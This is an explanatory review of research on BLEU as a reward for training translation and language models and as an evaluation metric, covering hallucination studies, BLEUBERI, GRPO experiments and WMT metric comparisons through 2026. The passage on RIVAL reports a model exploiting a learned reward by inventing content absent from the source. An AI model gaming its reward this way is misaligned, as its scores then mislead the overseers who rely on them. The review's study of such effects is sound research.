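The strongest evidence against the claim that training on BLEU makes text fluent but less faithful comes from Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German–English model on medical text and tested it on computing text (including software manuals), laws, the Koran and film subtitles. Translation models often hallucinate when the subject changes like this. They then refined the model with minimum risk training, using 1 minus smoothed BLEU as the loss and four sampled translations per sentence.

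Two native German speakers rated the translations. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source. The experiment included models trained with and without label smoothing, which stops a model from putting all its probability on the reference's next word. Each figure for unfamiliar text is based on 500 translations.

| Model | Hallucinations, unfamiliar text | BLEU, unfamiliar text | BLEU, medical text |
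|---|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | 35% | 9.7 | 58.3 |
| The same, then BLEU training | 29% | 10.2 | 58.4 |
| With label smoothing | 33% | 11.2 | 58.9 |
| The same, then BLEU training | 26% | 12.0 | 58.8 |

Both reductions in hallucination are statistically significant. On medical text, only 1–2% of the original models' translations were hallucinations, and BLEU training barely changed the BLEU score, so a developer who tested the models only on familiar text would have seen no benefit.

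In two examples, BLEU training brought the translation closer to the source, the opposite of the effect its critics describe. In the first, the source meant "We found him". The original model wrote "Do not pass it", and the BLEU-trained model wrote "We have found it". In the second, the source was a line from the Koran telling readers not to listen to those who deny the truth. The original model wrote "Do not drive or use machines", a phrase typical of medicine leaflets. The BLEU-trained model wrote "Do not apply to dleugner", a garbled attempt at the German word for deniers. Raters marked this as less fluent, but it did attempt to translate the source.

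Wang and Sennrich attribute the improvement to exposure bias. A model trained only to continue correct translations can learn to rely too heavily on the words already written. If it starts translating an unfamiliar sentence badly, it may continue with fluent text unrelated to the source. Minimum risk training gives such a translation a low reward.

To test this account, they measured the probability that each model gave to the words of the correct translation and to those of random medical sentences of the same length. The original model gave clearly higher probability to the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, the two probabilities were about the same, so once the model had started on the wrong sentence, they did not steer it back to the correct one. BLEU training widened the gap between the two probabilities at later positions.

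The same account explains why a more thorough search can produce worse translations. Translation programs usually keep several partial translations at each step and extend the most probable ones. If a program keeps more of them, a translation that begins badly is more likely to be kept long enough to become the most probable one. When Wang and Sennrich increased the number from 4 to 50, hallucinations rose from 33% to 39% in the original model with label smoothing and from 26% to 32% after BLEU training. The BLEU-trained model hallucinated less at both settings, although the more thorough search still made it worse.

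In a follow-up, *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) directly measured how much models rely on the source. They traced each prediction back through the network and divided the credit between the source words and the words already written, so that the shares add up to 100%. When they started an English–French translation with words from an unrelated sentence, the source's share fell sharply, even after a single word. Of the models they compared, the one trained with minimum risk training kept the largest share for the source.

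However, this effect may have little to do with BLEU. Voita and colleagues also trained a model in the ordinary way, without a BLEU reward, but replaced 10% of the words in the reference translations it read with random ones. This model also relied more on the source. Wang and Sennrich tested no other reward, so training on imperfect text may have reduced the hallucinations, and BLEU may have been needed only to tell related translations from unrelated ones.

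### Why the results differ

BLEU is much better at detecting a sentence unrelated to the source than a sentence with one false detail. In both of Wang and Sennrich's examples, the hallucination shares at most one word with the reference, so its reward is close to zero and almost any attempt at translation will score higher. The Grateful Dead sentence shares most of its words with the reference and scores higher than two true sentences. Training on BLEU could therefore reduce wholesale hallucination and still fail to correct errors in names, numbers and negations. Wang and Sennrich did not count these smaller errors separately.

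The quality of the references also matters. A translation reference usually conveys what the source says, so output that moves closer to the reference generally moves closer to the source too. But on WikiBIO, matching the reference more closely often means adding information that isn't in the table.

Flawed references do not necessarily make BLEU training worse than next-word training, though. *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) used medical abstracts whose English text often included a title missing from the German. After ordinary training, the English–German model translated a title about work strain and sleep quality as just "Zusammenfassung" ("Summary"). After minimum risk training on BLEU, it translated the whole title. In a second example, the ordinarily trained model omitted the sports clothing that a study was about, while the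 BLEU-trained model included it. Saunders and Byrne did not count hallucinations, so these two examples are only suggestive. Their references also left information out, whereas those in WikiBIO add it.

The human votes on adequacy in the previous section also show no sign of lost meaning, since they slightly favoured a BLEU-trained translation model over the original. But none of these experiments isolates how a BLEU reward affects faithfulness. A proper test would train copies of one model on the same tables with next-word prediction, a BLEU reward and a PARENT reward, then have people check the facts in all three sets of output.

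Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) came closer to this design in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, but used ROUGE instead of BLEU as the reward. They trained T5, a Google language model, to summarise news articles, and rewarded it for the number of single words its summary shared with a human one. BLEU rose from 0.077 to 0.095, while an automatic measure of whether the article supported the summary fell from 0.654 to 0.622. When they first trained T5 on human summaries and then applied the reward, they reported improvement on all metrics. The automatic measure strongly favours copying, since summaries that just repeated an article's first three sentences scored 0.993. The score may therefore have fallen because the model copied less, not because it made more false statements.

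## Can BLEU serve as a reward for today's large language models?

BLEU can serve as a reward when a language model has good references to learn from. It has done much better than random rewards and, in the most favourable study, nearly as well as a learned reward. It has seldom beaten plain fine-tuning, which is next-word training on the same references. The main experiments used models from 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's much stronger models.

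The strongest case for BLEU as a reward comes from *BLEUBERI*, a 2025 study led by researchers at the University of Maryland. It tested whether BLEU could replace the reward model that developers often use to train chatbots to follow general instructions, such as to draft a letter or explain a fact. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between answers to predict which answer they would prefer.

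### Agreement with chatbot users

The team used about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question and choose between two chatbots' replies. They left out ties and had several language models write references. They then checked how often the user had chosen the answer with the higher score.

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
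| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 75.6%, but the 77.6% in the results section is more likely to be right. The results section also gives the smaller model's score as 76.7%, and the larger model ranked higher than the smaller one on a separate test of reward models. BLEU was therefore probably 3.4 points behind, not 1.4. If the two methods disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs, even 3.4 points is close to the margin of error for a sample of this size.

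BLEU did far better here than on the Twitter and Ubuntu replies that Liu and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that many instructions ask for particular facts or a particular format, which leaves less room for good answers to differ. In one example, the user asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and wanted the answer in JSON format. Both answers correctly said it was, but the one in JSON scored 8.7 and the one in prose scored 2.7, because the reference was also in JSON.

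Across the models that wrote references, BLEU also tended to agree less with users when the references were longer relative to the answers being compared (a correlation of −0.78). Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, while Claude's were only 1.6 times as long, and a single Claude reference gave over 72% agreement. In a larger sample of 18,219 pairs, BLEU did best on writing and code and poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

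### Training on BLEU

For training, the team collected 50,000 prompts, most related to writing. People wrote 45% of the references, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The team kept the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained it with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt and one pass through the data.

They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The Llama model could barely follow instructions, so they first gave it ordinary fine-tuning on all 50,000 prompts. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the judge.

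| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8-billion reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Random rewards did not meaningfully improve Qwen2.5-7B and made Qwen2.5-3B worse, so the BLEU scores did carry useful information. In the German–English experiment by Choshen and colleagues, by contrast, a constant reward worked almost as well as BLEU.

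Whether training with BLEU as the reward beats fine-tuning depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts. GRPO with BLEU as the reward beat one pass of fine-tuning on both Qwen models, but one pass involves far fewer updates than GRPO. With 1,250 updates each, fine-tuning was 1.2 points ahead on Qwen2.5-7B and 3.9 points ahead on Qwen2.5-3B, and the two methods were level on Llama. The Maryland team notes that the methods are too different for a strictly fair comparison.

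The choice of prompts also had a large effect. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 when trained on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on the easiest, which is below its starting score. Training with the reward model gave almost the same result whether the hard prompts were selected using BLEU or the reward model's own scores.

### Human preferences and factual accuracy

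Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the second in 52.5%. The Maryland team concluded that the two models were comparable.

That conclusion is generous to BLEU, because both percentages count ties in its favour. The second annotator preferred the other model's answer in 47.5% of cases, so BLEU would be behind if more than 5% of cases were ties. The annotators also agreed only moderately with each other. Both had co-written the paper, though they had not helped set up the comparison or seen any output beforehand.

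The results on factual accuracy are more favourable. The team used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence for each one. Its score combines the share of claims that the evidence supports with the number of supported claims, up to a limit.

| Questions | Fine-tuning | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (200 questions, many on recent facts) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
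| LongFact (100 questions) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (100 questions) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model also had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets. On FreshQA, the share was 63.9%, compared with 56.0% for the model trained with the reward model. This is further evidence that BLEU training doesn't make text less accurate, although VeriScore checks claims against the web, not a source text.

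VeriScore also makes mistakes. When asked about the oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022. VeriScore accepted this claim from the BLEU-trained model. In the same answer, it accepted a statement that Tanaka had lived through the Great Depression, then rejected an almost identical one. Safe statements like these also raise the score without answering the question. VeriScore is too erratic for the differences of two to four points on LongFact and AskHistorians to be reliable.

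### How much of the gain comes from copying?

Most of the improvement seems to come from the references. Fine-tuning on them for the same number of updates, which only teaches a model to imitate them, worked about as well as training with a BLEU reward, or better. Training with a BLEU reward is a looser kind of imitation because the model writes its own answers and learns to favour those that share more wording with the reference.

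The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B still differed from a plain imitator. Its answers were shorter and less repetitive than the fine-tuned version's, averaging 686 tokens (words or word pieces) instead of 947. It also began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which occurs in under 1% of the references. The model trained with the reward model similarly overused "Sure!". The Maryland team suspects that GRPO amplified tendencies already present in Qwen, which resembles the peakiness effect that Choshen and colleagues described. BLEU would do little to discourage such an opening, since one extra word barely changes the score of a long answer.

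Shi, Liu and colleagues separated the two effects more cleanly in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), though with ROUGE instead of BLEU. They first fine-tuned two models on references written by DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Each model then wrote five answers to every prompt, and the researchers used a scoring method to pick the best and the worst. They trained the models further to raise the probability of the best answer relative to the worst. The scores below are from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares the answers with GPT-4's.

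| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then ROUGE picks the answers | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then the model itself picks, without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then the model itself picks, with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Rewarding n-gram matches after the models had already learned to imitate the references raised their scores by about 2 points on AlpacaEval and 10 on Arena-Hard. But the models improved more when they judged their own answers, even without seeing a reference, and most when they could see one. The references clearly contain information that n-gram matching misses.

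The evidence is mixed on how good the references must be. In the 1,000-prompt experiment, *BLEUBERI* compared references from different sources by using each set to compute the BLEU reward for training Qwen2.5-7B.

| Source of the references | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Original mixture of human and model answers | 45.3 |
| Five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
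| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is far weaker than Claude, but its references were almost as useful as Claude's. Gemini was one of the strongest models available, yet training on its references barely improved on the starting score of 34.3, likely because they were too long. They averaged 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512, so the brevity penalty would reduce the score of even its longest answers by about a quarter.

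When Shi and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3's references with weaker ones from GPT-4o-mini, the final Llama model's score fell from 73.1 to 44.4 on AlpacaEval but only from 58.7 to 58.3 on Arena-Hard. Reference quality can therefore matter a great deal, depending on the benchmark.

All these experiments trained small models, with references that came from people or from models that already followed instructions well. A company developing a leading model may have no stronger model to imitate, so it would need experts to write the references or some way of choosing the best of its own model's answers. Nobody has shown that BLEU improves a model in that position.

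### Tests by other researchers

Later comparisons have been less favourable to BLEU. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 prompts with references from GPT-4o-mini. All the methods in this table used the same prompts, and the scores are averages over five instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
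|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |

BLEU again far outperformed random rewards, but this time it did worse than a reward model and fine-tuning. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because Jiang and colleagues chose theirs at random, and in the Maryland team's experiment random prompts gave a result 4.6 points lower than hard ones. Jiang's team was also comparing BLEU with its own method, so it had less reason to look for the best settings for BLEU.

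Their own method, in the last row, still matches words, but only the important ones. Before training, a language model lists the key points of each reference and picks out keywords for each point, which make up about 15% of the text. The content reward is the average, over all key points, of this fraction:

longest run of keywords in the same order in both texts / keywords in whichever text has more

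Other words may come between the keywords. Using keywords avoids BLEU's equal weighting of all words. A second reward uses short programs to check features such as length and formatting. The whole method scored eight points higher than BLEU on the larger model, though these style checks and the three references per prompt also contributed.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested the models that the Maryland team had released. On three chat benchmarks and one for creative writing, the BLEU-trained models averaged 19.7 for Qwen and 11.6 for Llama. The fairest comparison is with models that Bhaskar and colleagues trained using a reward model but without reasoning before the answer, which averaged 30.3 for Qwen and 19.3 for Llama on the same benchmarks. The training prompts also differed, so the reward is not the only possible cause of the gap. On one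 benchmark, Arena-Hard v2, the BLEU-trained Qwen model scored higher, 12.8 to 8.8.

BLEU is a particularly bad reward for short factual answers. In an example from *Med-U1* (2025), a study of medical questions, the reference is a full sentence that gives the ratio of a baby's weight to the placenta's at birth as "about 6:1". The model answered "6:01" and received a BLEU score of 0.01. An answer of "6:1" would have scored hardly any better because it is much shorter than the reference. *Med-U1* switched to a reward that combined exact matches with a version of ROUGE.

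### Translation with large language models

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of BLEU as a reward for translation by large language models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on about 13,000 examples of translation between English and Chinese. They tried three rewards: BLEU; COMETKiwi, a learned metric that compares the translation with the source and needs no reference; and the sum of the two. They left out the KL penalty, so the models were free to move far from their starting point. XCOMET in the table is another learned metric, which they did not use as a reward.

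| Reward for Qwen2.5-7B | English–Chinese BLEU | English–Chinese XCOMET | Chinese–English BLEU | Chinese–English XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.1 | 69.8 | 18.2 | 85.0 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 70.2 | 23.6 | 82.1 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 | 86.1 |
| BLEU + COMETKiwi | 41.0 | 76.4 | 24.0 | 86.2 |

Training on BLEU alone raised BLEU scores by nine points for translation into Chinese and five for translation into English, but XCOMET scores hardly changed for Chinese and fell for English. Feng and colleagues found that the BLEU reward led to more literal translations. On three language pairs absent from the training data, the BLEU-trained model averaged 76.6 on XCOMET, compared with 82.4 for the COMETKiwi-trained model and 78.5 for Alibaba's instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B.

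The mixed reward produced higher BLEU scores than the BLEU reward in both translation directions. It also did so for the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 36.3 into Chinese with the mixed reward and 33.7 with the BLEU reward. Wieting and colleagues found the same with their meaning-based reward in 2019. Their explanation was that BLEU is hard to learn from, and this may apply here too.

No human raters judged these translations. XCOMET and COMETKiwi come from the same family of metrics, so XCOMET may give higher scores to a model trained on COMETKiwi for reasons other than quality. The mixed reward is the safer choice on this evidence, because it did well on both kinds of metric.

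BLEU can also stabilize a learned reward that a model has begun to exploit. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied the translation of Chinese–English video subtitles for the company Bilibili. Its reward model learned to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 99.5% accuracy. When the Qwen model was trained with this reward, the reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's ratings of its translations improved at first and then got worse. The Qwen model had learned to add content that was not in the source.

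The reward model had only ever seen the original Qwen model's mistakes, so it could not recognise new ones. Li and colleagues therefore retrained it in rounds on the translations the Qwen model was currently producing. On the subtitles, GPT-4o's average rating rose to 3.68 in the second round but slipped to 3.53 in the third. To make training more stable, they had the reward model predict each translation's BLEU score as well. They preferred a prediction to the actual score because references can contain errors, and because a prediction can be made for text without a reference. These are the results after three rounds on news and other text from WMT:

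| Model | English–Chinese BLEU | English–Chinese COMETKiwi | Chinese–English BLEU | Chinese–English COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.5 | 65.4 | 25.6 | 68.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.8 | 71.4 | 32.2 | 71.9 |
| Learned reward, retrained each round | 30.1 | 71.9 | 26.7 | 73.3 |
| The same, with predicted BLEU | 39.4 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 73.6 |

Adding predicted BLEU raised the BLEU score by seven to nine points and slightly improved COMETKiwi. But the researchers did not report how this version performed on subtitles, where the model had invented content. The experiment therefore supports adding BLEU to a learned reward, but it does not show that this stops a model from inventing content.

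### BLEU or chrF++?

Some recent translation studies still reward matching strings but use chrF++ instead of BLEU. chrF++ compares runs of characters as well as single words and word pairs, so a nearly correct word form gets partial credit and the reward can rise gradually as the model improves. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two rewards on languages with little training data. On average, chrF++ scores rose by 1.60 points with BLEU as the reward, 2.47 with chrF++ and 2.41 with a combination of both. The comparison favours chrF++ because it was also the measure of success, but BLEU's gain was consistently smaller across models and languages. *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize* (2026), a study of speech translation, also tried both rewards and kept chrF++.

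BLEU did better in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025), which compared it with ROUGE and METEOR as rewards for answering questions about recordings. Each reward gave the best result on its own metric, and BLEU gave the highest average across all the metrics. These metrics all compare the answer with a reference text, so the average doesn't show whether listeners would have found the answers better.

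The same study tried adding the reference to each group of sampled answers, much as Shen and colleagues had done in minimum risk training. This raised BLEU for speech translation, which the model had already learned, but lowered it for question answering, which was new to the model. The researchers suspected that adding the reference made training less stable when the model had more to learn, a risk Choshen and colleagues had warned of.

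## Do learned metrics agree with human judges better than BLEU?

Learned metrics agreed with human judges clearly better than BLEU in the large comparisons from 2021 to 2024. In 2025, on harder texts in more languages, BLEU did better than COMET and MetricX, two of the best-known learned metrics. In 2026, string matching and COMET did about equally well. Large language models that grade translations are now best at comparing whole systems, but they cost far more to run.

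### How the successors work

The simplest successor, chrF, is not learned. It matches runs of one to six characters instead of whole words. A program computes precision and recall for each length, averages each of them over the six lengths, and combines the averages P and R:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

Recall counts for more than precision in this formula. If the candidate has "patients" and the reference has "patient", R is 1 and P is 0.80, so the word scores 0.95, while BLEU counts no match. Matching characters helps with word endings but doesn't measure meaning. In the tablets example, Candidate A, which omits "not", has a chrF score of 0.88 when spaces are ignored, while Candidate B, the correct paraphrase, has 0.38.

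BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each word of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. The program compares every candidate word with every reference word by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. It then computes:

precision = average, over the candidate's words, of the highest similarity to any reference word

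recall = average, over the reference's words, of the highest similarity to any candidate word

The score is usually the harmonic mean of precision and recall. "Pills" now counts as a close match for "tablets", but omitting "not" still lowers the score only slightly. If the eight words of Candidate A match perfectly and the reference's "not" matches nothing, precision is 1, recall is 8/9, and the score is 0.94. A related metric, YiSi-1, gives rarer words more weight.

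Unlike BERTScore, BLEURT is trained on human ratings. According to Shu and colleagues, BLEURT's developers first trained the language model BERT on artificial data to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU and BERTScore, and then trained it on human ratings from WMT's 2017 to 2019 competitions. The network takes the candidate and the reference and outputs one number, which has no fixed range.

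COMET also uses the source text. The 2022 version, COMET-22, turns the source, the candidate and the reference into one vector each, and another network predicts a human rating from the three vectors. It can therefore learn to use information in the source that the reference lacks. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), it was trained on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 and one other collection. A related metric, COMETKiwi, does not use the reference. A later one, xCOMET, also marks the errors it detects.

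MetricX, from Google, uses larger language models. Its developers train it in two stages, first on ordinary ratings and then on a mixture that includes ratings derived from marked errors. The 2024 version predicts an error score from 0 (perfect) to 25, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains. The 2025 version builds on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

The newest approach needs no training on ratings. A developer gives a general-purpose language model the source and the translation, sometimes with a reference, and asks for a grade. Prompts vary widely. One 2025 WMT entry has the model give seven marks for qualities such as accuracy and fluency before an overall grade from 0 to 100. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) asks the model only for a score, without having it list errors or give reasons, because this is cheaper. Tencent's evaluation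 program TransRubric has the model list each error with its type and severity before it gives a score.

### How people mark errors

A better metric is hard to recognise if the human ratings are poor. Many older ratings came from crowdworkers who gave each translation a single number. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, professional translators instead mark every error and label it with a category and a severity. In its instructions, WMT (2026) defines a minor error as an imperfection that leaves the core message intact, such as awkward phrasing, and a major error as one that confuses the meaning or misrepresents the source.

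The score is calculated from the marked errors, usually by deducting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Candidate A would lose 5 points for telling the patient to take the tablets with milk. Candidate B would lose 1 point if the translator thought "should" was too weak for "must", and none otherwise. This correctly ranks B above A, the reverse of BLEU's ranking.

Error span annotation (ESA) is a cheaper version. Raters mark errors and their severity but not their category, then set a slider between 0% ("broken") and 100% ("perfect"). WMT used ESA for 14 of 16 language pairs in 2025. In 2026, WMT showed raters three systems' translations at once so they could compare them.

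These ratings still vary widely from person to person. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten annotators with degrees in English score 651 translations between English and Chinese. The standard deviation of the scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points out of 100, so no metric can be expected to match a single rater closely.

### The learned metrics' lead, 2021–2024

Kocmi and colleagues (2021) tested BLEU's successors on the same pairs of systems. The table shows how often each metric gave the higher score to the system that the judges preferred.

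| Metric | All pairs | Pairs with a significant human preference |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| BLEURT | 80.0% | 93.8% |
| BERTScore | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% |

When the judges had a clear preference, COMET contradicted them in 3.5% of cases and BLEU in 11.8%. Training on human ratings seems to account for much of COMET's advantage over BLEU, since BERTScore, which has no such training, falls about halfway between the two. COMET may also have been helped by the judging format, because the judges gave each translation a single score, much like the ratings COMET was trained on.

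The 2022 WMT metrics task removed that objection by using MQM ratings from professionals. It covered English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English, with 54 human and machine systems in all. The organisers found that learned metrics did better than word-matching metrics across different kinds of text, and they included "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their results.

The table below follows the same metrics through later WMT tasks. The 2022 figures are the share of system pairs that each metric ranked in the same order as the human judges. The other figures average several measures of agreement with the judges, for both systems and segments. The measures, languages and texts changed between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

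| Year | Language pairs | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | That year's MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | 0.708 | 0.734 | 0.839 | 0.850 |
| 2023 | 3 | 0.696 | 0.694 | 0.779 | 0.808 |
| 2024 | 3 | 0.589 | 0.608 | 0.688 | 0.721 |
| 2025 | 14 | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.624 | 0.621 |
| 2026 | 8 | 0.725 (spBLEU) | 0.746 | 0.736 | – |

spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces instead of words. In 2025 it scored 0.668, close to BLEU's 0.657.

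### Why BLEU did well in 2025

Lavie and colleagues tested 48 automatic methods, including 12 language models that all received the same simple prompt. At the system level they used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which compares how certain the metric and the judges are about each pair of systems:

SPA = average over all pairs of (1 − |p_metric − p_human|)

Each p is the p-value of a test of whether one system is better than the other. If the judges' ratings don't clearly separate two systems (p = 0.5) but the metric's scores do (p = 0.01), the pair scores 0.51. Ordinary accuracy would give it 1 or 0, depending on a difference that might be due to chance. At the segment level, Lavie and colleagues compared only translations of the same source and gave metrics credit for ties where the judges' ratings also tied.

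| Method | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3, with reference) | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 |

BLEU agreed with human judges better than COMET-22 and MetricX-25 did at both levels, although the gap on segments was tiny. This casts some doubt on the competition's provisional ranking, which had relied on learned metrics and language models.

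With ordinary pairwise accuracy, BLEU scored 0.767 and COMET-22 scored 0.701, almost the same as before, so the new measure is not the reason. A better explanation is that some competing translation systems had been tuned on learned metrics, which then overrated them. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* had warned of a similar bias towards systems that use such metrics to choose among candidate translations. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and MetricX-25 to 0.756, while BLEU stayed at 0.769.

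That explains the gap but not why the learned metrics lost their earlier lead. For the 2025 texts, the organisers deliberately picked difficult passages, most of them longer than a sentence, and languages such as Bhojpuri and Icelandic. Much of this was unlike the learned metrics' training data. Lavie and colleagues offered these differences as possible causes and called for more analysis.

BLEU's result also depended heavily on the quality of the references. Its average system-level agreement was 0.15 lower in three language pairs with mediocre references than in pairs where judges ranked the reference above every system. COMET-22's was only 0.04 lower. For English–Russian, the human reference placed between ninth and eleventh of 19. *REBEAL* (2026) argues more broadly that human references are no longer the best translations and that metrics do not detect this.

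The language models' segment scores were weak. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.176, below the 0.193 of a control program given the source text without the translation. A likely reason is that the models gave many translations the same round number, although Lavie and colleagues did not establish this.

### The 2026 results

Stronger language models did much better a year later. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from the 2026 task for eight priority language directions. The system-level measure is again SPA, but the segment-level measure is now a Pearson correlation between differences in the metric's scores and differences in the judges' scores.

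| Method | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Both language models worked without a reference. Their lead was much larger for segments than for systems. COMET-22 beat spBLEU on segments but lost to it on systems. A developer who only wanted to rank systems would have gained little from replacing spBLEU with any of the older learned metrics here.

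The references may have affected these results. WMT announced that any references in 2026 would be machine translations that people had edited or that a program had selected. Such a reference shares wording with the output of the system that produced it, so string matching could favour that system and others like it.

Smaller language models can grade translations well. The WMT organisers subtitled their 2026 findings "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with people better at the system level than older neural metrics did.

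### How large a difference people notice

Kocmi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that human judges agree with a metric's ranking of two systems 80% of the time when one leads by 2.34 points on BLEU, or by 0.56 points on COMET-22 with scores multiplied by 100. A one-point gain on COMET-22 is therefore much stronger evidence of improvement than a one-point gain on BLEU.

Lavie and colleagues used the 2025 data to calculate how large a system's lead in metric score must be for an 80% chance that judges significantly prefer that system. They also calculated how large the lead must be for an 80% chance that the difference in metric scores is statistically significant.

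| Metric | Lead for significant human preference | Lead for significant metric difference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| COMET-22 (× 100) | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 | 1.5 |

For all four metrics, a score difference can be statistically reliable but still much too small for people to be likely to confirm it. The thresholds also differ between studies. COMET's threshold is three times its 2024 estimate, while BLEU's is only 1.3 times. The two studies used different criteria, but the larger change for COMET is consistent with its weaker results in 2025.

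### What still speaks for BLEU

BLEU costs almost nothing to run. Garland and Berger designed their language-model judge to be extremely cheap, but it still processed 68.2 million input tokens and generated 10.7 million output tokens to score the 2026 WMT test data.

BLEU also always gives the same score for the same text and settings. By contrast, when the Hunyuan team scored each translation ten times with TransRubric, the scores had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, though the scores from ten human annotators varied far more. Anyone can also trace a BLEU score to the n-grams that matched, whereas a learned metric computes its score from millions or billions of parameters.

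BLEU needs only reference translations and a way to split text into words, not ratings or training text in the language. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two closely related languages of Namibia and Angola, treats COMET-22 scores as only suggestive because COMET-22 had no training data in either language. The plan includes BLEU for comparison with older work, but its main metric is chrF++, which copes better with the languages' long, many-part words.

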